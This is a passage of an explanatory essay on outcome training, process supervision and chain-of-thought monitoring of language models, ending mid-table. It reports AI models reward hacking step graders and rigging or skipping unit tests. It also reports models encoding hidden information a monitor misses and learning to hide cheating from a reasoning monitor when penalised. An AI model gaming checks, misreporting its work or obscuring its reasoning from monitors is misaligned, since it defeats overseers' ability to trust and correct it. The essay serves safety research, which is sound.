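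Practice also costs little because a program marks the answers. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates of 32 questions each. DeepSeek could not have paid people to write or correct nearly that many worked solutions.

The updates reinforced habits that nobody had asked for. DeepSeek found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's reasoning during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after about 8,000 updates. The reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

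Catching mistakes helps so much because errors compound. If a model gets each step of a twenty-step problem right 90% of the time, it will get through all twenty only 12% of the time (0.9^20). If it learns to notice and repair four out of five of its mistakes, each step succeeds 98% of the time and the whole chain 67% of the time. This invented example shows how one general habit can produce a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1. Voting can't do this, because every attempt starts from scratch with the same chance of error at each step.

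A scaffold can prompt a model to check its work, and Auto-GPT's prompt had a field for self-criticism. But a model trained on human writing has seen few good examples of checking because, as DeepSeek points out, the solutions people write down tend to leave out reflection and verification. Prompting probably produces an imitation of self-criticism that may not find the error. Outcome training strengthens the kinds of checking that lead to right answers. Through it, R1 also learned to match its effort to the problem, using under 100 tokens on trivial sums and more than 18,000 on the hardest competition problems.

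Outcome training worked where a program could check the answers. DeepSeek wrote that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, where it relied on human-made data and only a few hundred reinforcement learning updates. Designed agents therefore had better prospects in work that cannot be graded automatically, but most of the famous benchmarks use automatically graded tasks.

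### Did designed agents get a fair chance?

Christiano had suggested there might be an "overhang". Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models, and if they put only millions into agents built on top, cheap improvements would accumulate unused. Cotton-Barratt likewise suspected that scaffolding still offered easy gains because so few people had invested in it. The imbalance has probably grown since. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the laboratories are concentrating on more computing power for reinforcement learning, which it credits with the major recent gains. Kourabi and Patel had predicted this the previous June, so they are judging their own forecast, but the o3 results also support it. Nobody put comparable effort into designed agents, so the scores above can't show what such an effort would have achieved.

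Lack of money does not explain the first big gap, however. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1-Zero's outcome training at $202,000, and of the whole R1 project at $294,000, assuming $2 per chip per hour. These figures leave out earlier experiments on a smaller model and the base model, which a designed agent would have needed too. Even if the true cost was several times higher, a well-funded start-up could have spent as much on a scaffold, and had good commercial reasons to in the year and a half between Auto-GPT and o1. Christiano observed in 2023 that developers had already explored tools like Auto-GPT several times independently. Many people worked on scaffolding, though not at the scale of a laboratory's main project.

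The olympiad result also suggests that more engineering would have had diminishing returns. The simplest filter gave 70% of the scaffold's gain on Codeforces, and the more sophisticated parts gave the rest. A better scaffold would have needed better judgement of programs, either from a better model or from engineers who knew the subject. Engineers would also have had to start again for each new field. Outcome training needs new tasks and checkers for each field as well, which is expensive, but habits the model learns, such as checking its work, carry over.

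The investment objection is stronger for long agent tasks, where a scaffold has to keep track of memories, files and unfinished work over hours. Voting and filtering hardly test that ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead in software repair suggests that good models in good scaffolds could have improved further. There is little evidence on either side, because from 2025 the strongest models available for scaffolding had themselves been trained on outcomes.

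### What scaffolds still add

Scaffolds continued to improve the models that had replaced designed agents. Voting raised R1's score on AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a scaffold much like o1-ioi's. It generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from them in rotation. With it, gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, became the first open-weight model to reach gold-medal level at an olympiad, in 2025. An outsider with a good scaffold can therefore close some of the gap with a leading laboratory.

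In the most striking case, from September 2026, the choice of scaffold changed a frontier model's score by 37 points. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best model scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% in a standard scaffold that treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% on the same day in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

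That is good evidence against the idea that scaffolds no longer matter, but it does little to show that designed agents could have competed. The model in both runs was Astra, and the 62.7% it reached in the standard scaffold was already more than a hundred times the best score in March. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to use those features, in which case the 37 points partly reflect training. And a scaffold can improve performance without making an agent more legible, because software that manages a model's memory doesn't necessarily set out the model's goals or plans for a person to read, as the scaffold in Smallville did.

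### The experiment nobody ran

A decisive test would have trained copies of one base model in two ways. One version would have learned only from human-written examples and ratings of individual answers, while the other would also have had outcome training. Each version would then have run both in a bare loop and in the best readable scaffold its team could build. The designed agent is the version without outcome training, running in its scaffold. Its team would have needed the same total budget as the outcome-training team, including salaries and computing time.

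If voting counts as a scaffold, DeepSeek's AIME results cover three of the four combinations of model (V3 or R1) and setup (alone or in a scaffold). V3 alone scored 39.2%, R1 alone scored 79.8%, and R1 with voting scored 86.7%. The results don't include V3 in a serious scaffold. To beat R1 alone, that scaffold would have had to add more than 40 points to V3's score, about six times what voting added to R1's.

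The tasks would have had to include long jobs and work with no automatic marking, and to stay secret from both teams until the end. Repeating the test at one, ten and a hundred times the budget would have shown whether designed agents needed a larger budget to match outcome-trained ones or stopped improving at a lower level.

At the prices DeepSeek reported, the smallest version would have cost less than a million dollars, most of it for engineers. Any leading laboratory could have paid for it in early 2025, and so could a government or a large charity, using DeepSeek's published weights. The main complication would have been keeping text written by outcome-trained models out of the designed agent's training data. DeepSeek showed that a model with only 1.5 billion weights, trained just to imitate text that R1 had written, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. A team that trained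 its designed agent on such text would have been using the results of outcome training while claiming to do without it.

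## Rewarding the steps instead of the result

Developers had an option between giving a model no practice at its tasks and rewarding it only for success. Under process supervision, an overseer judges each step the model takes before anyone knows how the task turns out, and training reinforces the steps the overseer approves of. The model still learns from practice, but it learns to take steps that somebody understood and thought sensible. In 2023 there was good evidence, at least in mathematics, that this made models better as well as easier to understand.

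### A right answer with a wrong step

For a solution of several steps, the two rewards are:

outcome reward for step t = 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0

process reward for step t = 1 if the overseer finds no mistake in steps 1 to t, otherwise 0

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give several solutions that the two rewards grade differently. In one problem, a leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet that Julia rows. She rows twenty feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The right answer is 16 litres. A model trained on final answers wrote this, slightly shortened:

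| Step | What the model wrote | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Julia rows 20/16 = 1.25 feet a second | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The shore is 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet away | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | For every 10 feet, the boat takes in 2/10 = 0.2 litres | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Over 80 feet, it takes in 1.6 litres | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Final answer: 16 | 1 | 0 |

Step 3 gives the water per foot as if it were the water per ten feet. Step 4 misplaces a decimal point, but the model still answers 16. The outcome reward reinforces all five steps equally, which also trains the model to give answers that contradict the line above. The process reward reinforces only the first two steps. The written steps did not produce the 16, so they would mislead an overseer who relied on them.

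### Building a step grader

No developer can pay people to mark every step of millions of attempts, so developers train a second model to predict the marks. Researchers call this second model a process reward model, or less formally a step grader. The model they want to improve first writes solutions, one step per line. People mark the first wrong step in each solution, which labels the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. The grader, itself a language model, then learns to predict the label after each step. An answer grader, or outcome reward model, learns the same way, but its labels record only whether the final answer was right.

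A step grader can be used to choose among solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model write many solutions to a problem. They multiplied the probabilities that the grader gave to each solution's steps and submitted the solution with the highest product. Suppose, for illustration, that a grader gives each step of a sound five-step solution a probability of 0.95, for a product of 0.77. If it gives the steps of the boat solution 0.98, 0.98, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the product is 0.004, and the solution is rejected although its answer is right. A weakness of the rule is that it favours short solutions, since ten sound steps at 0.95 score only 0.60 while a single step scores 0.95.

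Researchers can also use the grader's scores to train the model. Uesato and colleagues had their model propose 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one the grader scored highest, and continued from there until the model gave a final answer. They then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions, and repeated the process for five rounds. Other methods add the step scores to the reward in reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's.

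Training a model requires a much more reliable grader than choosing among its solutions does. When the grader only chooses among solutions, the model that writes them stays the same, and an occasional misjudgement affects one answer. In training, the model changes towards whatever the grader scores highly, so it will keep finding solutions that the grader wrongly rewards and producing more like them.

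### The case for process, and the early tests

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the general case for rewarding steps in 2022. Their organisation, Ought, was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, and many of the tasks they cared about had no result that anyone could check quickly. For example, when someone reviews the literature to find out whether iron supplements will help them, there is no known answer to compare the conclusion with, but a competent reader can judge the steps that led to it. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, and training models on those. They also argued that this would be safer, because rewarding outcomes in practice means rewarding a measurement of outcomes, and it may be easier for a capable enough system to corrupt the measurement than to do the work.

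Stuhlmüller and Byun did not expect process-based systems to win by default. They wrote that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any one measure, and that it had already displaced more structured designs in vision and language. They hoped that good process-based methods would weaken the pressure to optimise everything for results, and that people would switch to them if early advanced systems caused trouble, provided the know-how existed by then. One reader asked why anyone maintaining a process-based system would keep each part meaningful when tuning the whole for results would make it score better. Stuhlmüller and Byun had partly answered this by predicting that process-based systems could help keep themselves process-based, but this remained the weakest part of their case.

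Later that year, Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran what they described as the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task. They used a model with 70 billion weights and school-level word problems from a test called GSM8K. They counted wrong final answers, and had people look for wrong steps in solutions whose final answers were right:

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
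|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then training against an answer grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training against a step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows the system submitted the most common of 96 answers, and in the last two the grader helped choose the answer. Process and outcome training got about the same number of answers right. Training directly on right answers led to more bad reasoning, although the estimates are rough. The 19.8% figure is the middle of a range from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether one rater or both had to spot an error.

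Surprisingly, the answer grader's predictions matched the labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the grader found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warned that mathematics might be a special case, because wrong steps there seldom lead to right answers, but flattering or manipulating a user may well improve the user's ratings. Their rule of thumb was to reward outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and to reward steps elsewhere.

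Lightman and colleagues made the strongest case for step graders. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from a harder mathematics test called MATH, and built their graders from GPT-4. On 500 problems held back for testing, the step grader chose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. An answer grader did so about 72% of the time, a figure that *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) takes from their chart. On 234 questions from recent school exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step grader scored 72.9%, the answer grader 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

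The two large graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, which the large step grader had labelled. Step grading won by about eight points. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that this gain is equivalent to an eightfold increase in training compute, assuming that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method was also the more capable one. But they had deliberately left the solution-writing model unchanged, so they had shown only that step graders were good at choosing among the solutions it wrote.

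### Why step graders failed as a training signal

DeepSeek tried process rewards early in its work on R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that a learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", because the model learns to score well without reasoning well. The developer then has to keep retraining the grader.

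The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* extends the objection about reward hacking to all learned graders, including answer graders. DeepSeek therefore relied only on automatic checks for mathematics and code. It did use learned graders to make R1 more helpful, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in a late stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

This is consistent with the results of Uesato and colleagues, who did better with learned graders than by checking final answers directly. Their model went through five rounds of training, whereas R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates. A grader can be good enough for a short training run and still have errors that a model learns to exploit in a much longer one.

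Experiments on small open models illustrate those errors. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a reward that subtracted an average score at every step, so longer solutions lost more. The model learned to put its whole solution into one enormous step, which defeats the purpose of a grader meant to locate the mistake. Adding a check on the final answer helped, but training collapsed after 365 updates when the step rewards in that mixture were doubled.

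*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found other exploits in a model with seven billion weights. When trained against a conventional step grader, the model ended up giving empty or nonsensical responses that the grader scored highly. A grader trained without step labels worked for considerably longer, but the model eventually learned to write one step and stop. When a grader was trained instead on Lightman and colleagues' solutions, relabelled by the second grader, the trivial responses disappeared, but the model exploited it by writing its full solution as one long step. Larger graders might be harder to exploit, but they would also have to grade larger models.

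The same thing happens with agents. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a grader on 10,000 of an agent's attempts, then used its scores to train the agent. The agent's process reward kept rising, while its success rate peaked and then fell. One cause is that the agent changes during training and starts to behave in ways unlike the attempts the grader was trained on. Training a new grader on the agent's latest attempts reduces this mismatch, but people or machines then have to label those attempts. Rewarding reasoning that looks good can also make the reasoning misleading.

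### What the labels would have cost

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* assumes at least five seconds per label, so marking 800,000 steps would take about 1,100 hours and cost $44,000 at an assumed wage of $40 an hour. A careful marker might need 30 seconds per step, which raises the cost to $267,000. The price quoted in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) for simple classification, $0.11 per 50 words, gives about $70,000 if a step has 40 words. These figures leave out recruitment and quality control, which were not trivial. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates, accepted 21, and later discarded the work of four of those.

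Using a step grader in training at DeepSeek's scale would have cost more. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had 100 steps, which is probably too high for the early part of training, the grader would have had to score 530 million steps. If people marked only 10,000 new solutions every 400 updates to keep the grader current, they would have had to label 26 batches of a million steps each.

| Job | Labels | At 5 seconds each | At 30 seconds each |
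|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues' training set | 800,000 | $44,000 | $267,000 |
| Refreshing a grader throughout a run like R1-Zero's | 26 million | $1.4 million | $8.7 million |
| Marking every step of that run | 530 million | $29 million | $177 million |

The middle figure could be lower. Lightman and colleagues got the same improvement from 2.6 times fewer labels by choosing solutions that were convincing but wrong, which would bring the figure down to between about $0.6 million and $3.3 million. More varied questions also help. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that 100,000 labelled samples from 100,000 different questions trained a better grader than 369,000 samples from only 12,000 questions in OpenAI's set. Labels could also come from machines, since *RLAIF vs. RLHF* puts the cost of judging a summary at $0.06 for a machine and $0.67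 for a person.

OpenAI or Google could have afforded any of the middle figures, but those sums would have strained a small laboratory. DeepSeek, for comparison, put the computing cost of training R1 at $294,000, not counting the base model. Even a rich laboratory had little reason to pay for step labels in mathematics and code, where a program could check the answers for almost nothing.

### Rewarding foresight

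Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, showed that rewarding steps is not enough to stop a model from planning to exploit its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for the rewards it helps to earn later, even when every step has a reward of its own. If the situation at step i is s, ordinary training favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected rewards from all later steps

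The method they proposed at Google DeepMind, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, favours the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can take as long as it likes over that estimate, and can even run a research project to make it, but must not use what actually happened after the action. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, provided each step looks useful to the overseer. Training gives it no reason to set up a trick that pays off three steps later.

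They tested this in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. The model was rewarded for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same output, so they were trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose while its score on proper, hidden tests stayed low. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did much better on the hidden tests, and this held across ten repetitions.

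In another setting, the model rewrote loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made loan decisions from the rewritten versions. Under ordinary training, it learned to encode the nationality in its text in a way that a monitor missed. The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent could obstruct a camera and be rewarded twice for the same block.

The experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for days. A model trained with MONA can still learn a single action that fools the overseer, such as telling users what they want to hear, and it may keep bad habits from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues accepted that the method would probably reduce performance, since it prevents an agent from learning brilliant strategies its overseer can't follow as well as harmful ones. They did not recommend MONA for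 the systems of 2025, whose dangers they considered limited, but wanted it ready for much stronger ones.

### The limit of the overseer's judgement

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the limit of process supervision with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging moves one at a time would have marked it down, and training would have made it rarer. A better overseer helps, but when a field contains good strategies that no available overseer recognises, process supervision limits how well an agent can perform, and spending more on the same overseer won't raise that limit.

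Human overseers struggled even with school mathematics. When Uesato and colleagues' raters judged whether a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step, their kappa was only 0.34, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. These are the cases in which a process reward differs from an outcome reward. On problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, the raters agreed almost perfectly on the first mistake in a solution, with a kappa of 0.915. Raters also had help that most real work would lack. Uesato and colleagues showed their raters a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer.

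It is often unclear what makes an agent's step correct. A web search that finds nothing may still have been sensible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers who built step graders for agents had to estimate whether an action was right from the outcome of the task. In mathematics, too, a popular way to avoid paying people to label steps is to run several continuations from a step and count how many reach the right answer. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) says these labels are noisy and take a lot of computation. PRIME, a method described in the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), derives step rewards from outcome labels alone.

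These methods may improve capability, but they lose much of what made process supervision safer. When step scores come from observed results, a step is rewarded for leading to success, whether or not anyone understands why it did. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such feedback for this reason. They found that multi-step exploits can return when the overseer's approval depends on outcomes, even if training optimizes only one step ahead. Much of the research labeled as process rewards is therefore closer to outcome training than to process supervision.

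Work from 2026 tries to make step judgements more reliable without relying so heavily on results. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a grader for systems that look up documents while they reason. The grader judges whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it. The paper also notes that most earlier research had stuck to formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned grader with contracts, which are automatic checks based on the input and output types each operation declares. A model can't persuade a contract, but a contract can confirm only that a search returned a list of documents, not that the search was a good idea. *VeriGate* (2026) advises against using a step grader as the main reward and proposes step-level supervision gated by a verifier. All three try to limit the grader's errors,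 but none supplies the judgement about long, open-ended work that MONA's overseer would need.

### Could more money have changed the result?

Paul Christiano had discussed much of this in the 2023 exchange about language agents. By process-based reinforcement learning he meant training that rewards an action according to an overseer's evaluation of it, perhaps after reading a justification or a debate, and not according to the consequences of carrying it out. He wanted to improve a model's performance with chains of thought and by splitting up tasks, and then train the model to produce the improved behaviour directly. He thought that training it by imitation would work badly, and that process-based rewards would carry about the same risk and have a much better chance of being competitive.

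He guessed that using them would reduce the probability of "deal-breaking uncompetitiveness" by perhaps 30%, compared with imitation alone. A probability of 70%, for example, would fall to 49%. He still saw a good chance that process-based training would fall short, in which case developers would need new techniques or have to use outcomes prudently in training. Another commenter thought the method was less clean than he did, because an overseer who discusses an action with many people and AI assistants already gives the model something to influence.

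The results so far fit Christiano's guess. For mathematics and code, more money would probably not have kept process-trained models level with outcome-trained ones. A shortage of data is a poor explanation for why they fell behind, because OpenAI published its 800,000 labels in May 2023 and anyone could train on them. Money could have bought better graders sooner, and a few well-funded teams could probably have fixed the problems of one-step and empty answers in 2023. But programs that check answers cost almost nothing to run and are much harder to fool than these graders. The likely result was training that relied mostly on checked answers, with some help from step scores, which brings back the incentive that process supervision was meant to remove.

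Research funding had a better chance of helping in areas where nobody had an easy way to check results, such as literature reviews, long investigations and most office work. Lightman and colleagues called process supervision underexplored and asked for tests outside mathematics. A programme of $20 million or so between 2022 and 2024 could have paid experts to judge steps in several of these areas, and could have shown whether graders stay reliable through long training. Perhaps it would have made process supervision the normal way to train agents for that work. It would have had to move quickly, since OpenAI had trained deep research on whole browsing tasks by early 2025.

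Even disappointing results from this research would have helped policymakers. Christiano thought the main purpose of technical work was to reduce how much a policy has to ask people to give up, and in 2023 nobody could say how much developers would give up under a ban on outcome training. Uesato and colleagues had already described rewards that depend on individual actions and not on their results in 2022, more than two years before the MONA experiments tested the idea. Training agents with and without such rewards at several budgets, on tasks longer than two steps, could have given a first estimate of the loss before o1 appeared.

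## Keeping written reasoning readable during outcome training

A laboratory that had given up on judging every reasoning step could still try something less ambitious, rewarding results as its rivals did while trying to keep its model's written reasoning readable. This requires no step labels and no step grader for the model to fool. The developer mostly has to avoid rewarding or punishing the reasoning for its content.

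OpenAI stated this rule early, and *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reproduces two of the statements. In the first, OpenAI said that its plan to monitor hidden reasoning required the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so it could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users. In the second, from December 2024, it said it avoided direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive text. The argument was plausible, but there was little evidence yet of what happens when a developer breaks the rule.

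### Breaking the rule on purpose

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported two sets of experiments at OpenAI. The first set tested whether the reasoning was worth protecting. OpenAI trained what was then its most capable model on programming tasks, in which it had to change a body of code until the code passed all its unit tests, small programs that check whether the code works. During training, the weaker GPT-4o checked each attempt for reward hacking, or cheating to earn the reward.

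During training the model found two tricks that worked in almost every task. One ended the test run early, and the other caused tests to be skipped. Once the researchers knew about a trick, a simple text search could find every use of it, so they could check how many cases the monitor had caught:

| What the monitor saw | Ending the run early | Skipping tests | Both tricks | Alarms that involved either trick |
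|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, final output and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates the monitor's accuracy, because the monitor was checking for any kind of cheating and some of its other alarms were probably justified. It also caught rarer tricks that worked on only one problem. The monitor flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them, and the researchers used its alarms to repair the tasks during training.

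In the second set, Baker and colleagues used the monitor's verdict as part of the reward. They trained a less capable model on the same kind of task, but let it edit the tests, which its instructions told it not to do. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed the edited tests and failed any of the originals. One copy of the model was rewarded whenever the tests passed. The other had a stricter reward:

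reward = 1 if the tests pass and the monitor raises no alarm, otherwise 0

This monitor read only the reasoning. The first copy cheated more and more as training went on, but it wrote openly about cheating, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. The second copy solved more problems honestly and cheated less. It still cheated at a significant rate, but by then the monitor caught almost none of it, because the reasoning described sensible ways to fix the code before the model changed a test.

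An invented example shows the danger. Suppose the first copy cheats in 600 of 1,000 attempts and the monitor catches 95% of the cheating, raising 570 alarms. The second copy cheats in 300 of 1,000 attempts and the monitor catches 2%, raising 6 alarms. A developer who sees only the alarms would conclude that cheating fell by 99%, when it fell by half.

For roughly the first quarter of training, the copy under pressure produced more honest solutions than the other copy and cheated no more often. The harm appeared later, and Baker and colleagues could see when because they had built tasks in which cheating was easy to measure. With such a measure, a developer could stop early and keep the gains. Most real tasks have no such measure, so Baker and colleagues recommended against putting this pressure on the reasoning.

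They also tried using the monitor only after training, discarding any attempt it flagged and sampling again, up to 32 times. This does not change the model's weights. But the openly cheating copy, taken midway through training, often produced no acceptable attempt in 32. A developer who used the monitor this way would have been accurately warned about the cheating but left with an unhelpful product.

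The cheating in these experiments was very simple, and a monitor that could also see the model's actions would have caught it easily. A complicated trick may be hard to carry out without revealing it in writing. Baker and colleagues make this point, but they expect the protection to weaken as larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### The clash with process supervision

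The two main ideas for keeping AI agents understandable were now in conflict, because process supervision improves reasoning by grading it and OpenAI's rule forbids grading it. Baker and colleagues describe their monitor reward as a form of process supervision and conclude that developers should keep some outcome training, so that models can reason with few constraints. They suggest that a developer might grade only part of the chain of thought, but did not test this.

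Grading a model's written reasoning is less likely to teach it to hide cheating if the model isn't also rewarded for results. In the experiment that punished a model for writing about cheating, the model was still rewarded for passing the tests by any means. Pure process supervision gives no reward for the result, so a hidden trick gains the model nothing unless it also impresses the overseer. The overseer could also judge the agent's proposed actions, as in Google DeepMind's MONA, and never grade the private reasoning. The risk is greatest in the mixture that developers found most practical, where a program checks the answer and a second model scores the steps.

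By 2026 there was a framework for predicting, before training starts, which rewards on reasoning do harm. It splits the total reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the reasoning text. The first part shapes what the model computes, and the second shapes what it writes. A developer then asks whether any text could earn the second reward and still accurately describe the computation that earns the first.

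| Reward on the reasoning text | Relation to the reward on the output | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for mentioning a cheat that still earns the output reward | In conflict | Harm |
| Bonus for writing everything in capital letters | Independent | None |
| Penalty for unsound steps in a proof | Aligned | Improvement |

The predictions held in tests where models tracked a series of coin flips or planted a flaw in a program. In the coin task, even a penalty on length led the model to use abbreviations that a reader couldn't decode. Models were also noticeably harder to train with conflicting rewards, which may be why some earlier experiments that included a monitor in the reward found no concealment.

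The framework also suggests that the harm in OpenAI's experiment came partly from the faulty tests. If cheating could never pass the tests, a penalty for writing about cheating would not conflict with the reward for passing. But developers rarely know every way of cheating that a task allows, so they can't be sure which row of the table applies. A blanket rule against grading the reasoning is cruder than the framework but easier to follow.

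### Damage without a monitor in the reward

The rule covers deliberate rewards on the reasoning, but training can also change the reasoning indirectly. Most simply, the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so if training teaches the model never to say something in its answers, it may also stop saying it in its reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites Drori and colleagues (2025) for this effect. OpenAI describes a related one, in which a model can more easily reach a well-rewarded answer by avoiding lines of thought that sometimes lead to a badly rewarded one.

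Even repairing faulty tasks can have this effect. Baker and colleagues fixed only the faults their monitor caught, so any cheating that left no trace in the reasoning still earned rewards. They found no sign of harm from this. Users can also add pressure if a summary of the reasoning affects which answer they prefer.

The reasoning can also reach a grader by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports, based on Anthropic's own disclosures, that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error also affected Opus 4.6, but in far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, was exposed as well, apparently because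 Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, estimates that noticing the main error should have taken a few hours, and that a process to catch such errors reliably would have taken a couple of weeks. One of its proposals is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of the examples contain reasoning, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. The earlier Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. For errors that rare, a developer could alter only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and check whether the reward changes.

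It isn't clear how much harm these errors did. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, but it thinks the main reason is spillover from the answers rather than the errors, because Anthropic's models don't separate thinking and answering sharply and sometimes think in the answer itself. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely heavily on readable reasoning when assessing risk, so protecting it was not a top priority.

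The same post credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning free from such pressure. In May 2026, however, OpenAI published a report on accidentally grading reasoning during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft and changed it to address the most important criticisms. Two of the leading developers had therefore broken the rule against grading reasoning during training, which one of them had championed.

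Yan and Hewitt found in October 2026 that reasoning can become uninformative even if nobody grades it, by design or by accident, and the only fault is in the reward for the answer. They gave three open models tasks in which the reward contradicted the instructions:

| Task | What the instructions asked for | What the reward paid for | Share of answers that followed the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceed the limit | 100% |
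| Judging | Score two answers that people liked equally | Favour the answer from a Gemini model over one from a Claude model | 98% |
| Programming | Pass every test | Pass some tests and fail at least one | 62% |

The shares are averages over the three models. Copies trained on the correct reward behaved this way in none of the writing or judging answers and in about 14% of the programming ones. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the attempts that followed the faulty reward. Its average score was 0.13 or 0.17, depending on how Yan and Hewitt defined what it had to detect, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.25 and perfect monitoring scores 1. It scored below random guessing because it rarely flagged anything.

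In the writing task, the models reasoned about keeping to the word limit and then wrote up to three times too much. In some programming runs, their reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". The models hadn't necessarily learned to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt think a model mainly discusses what its prompt mentions, while training adjusts its answers towards whatever earns reward. A stronger monitor barely helped, since the reasoning often contained nothing for it to detect.

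Real mistakes in rewards are usually subtler than rewarding the opposite of the instructions. Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt to test whether this contradiction was the cause, and the average score stayed about as low, at 0.19 compared with 0.21 before. It rose for one of the three models, whose longer lists of topics hinted to the monitor that a long answer was coming. The result is worrying for developers who carefully follow OpenAI's rule, because the rule doesn't address faulty rewards, and every large collection of training tasks has some.

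### What it costs to keep models that think aloud

Baker and colleagues' model was more capable, at least early in training, when the monitor's verdict was part of its reward, and a developer who keeps the monitor out of training gives up that gain. The rule also prevents the developer from rewarding brevity, which would make long chains of thought shorter and cheaper to run.

OpenAI studied another cost in December 2025, in the blog post that accompanied *Monitoring Monitorability*. It trained a family of models, using up to a hundred times as much computing power in the initial training of some as of others. It then gave each model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming, and varied how long each one thought before answering. To measure monitorability, it had built 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In some of these, the researchers slip a hint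 into a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer.

Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, which is why a developer might swap a large model for a smaller one that thinks longer. The following numbers are invented to show how the trade works:

| Option | Computing units per token | Tokens written | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
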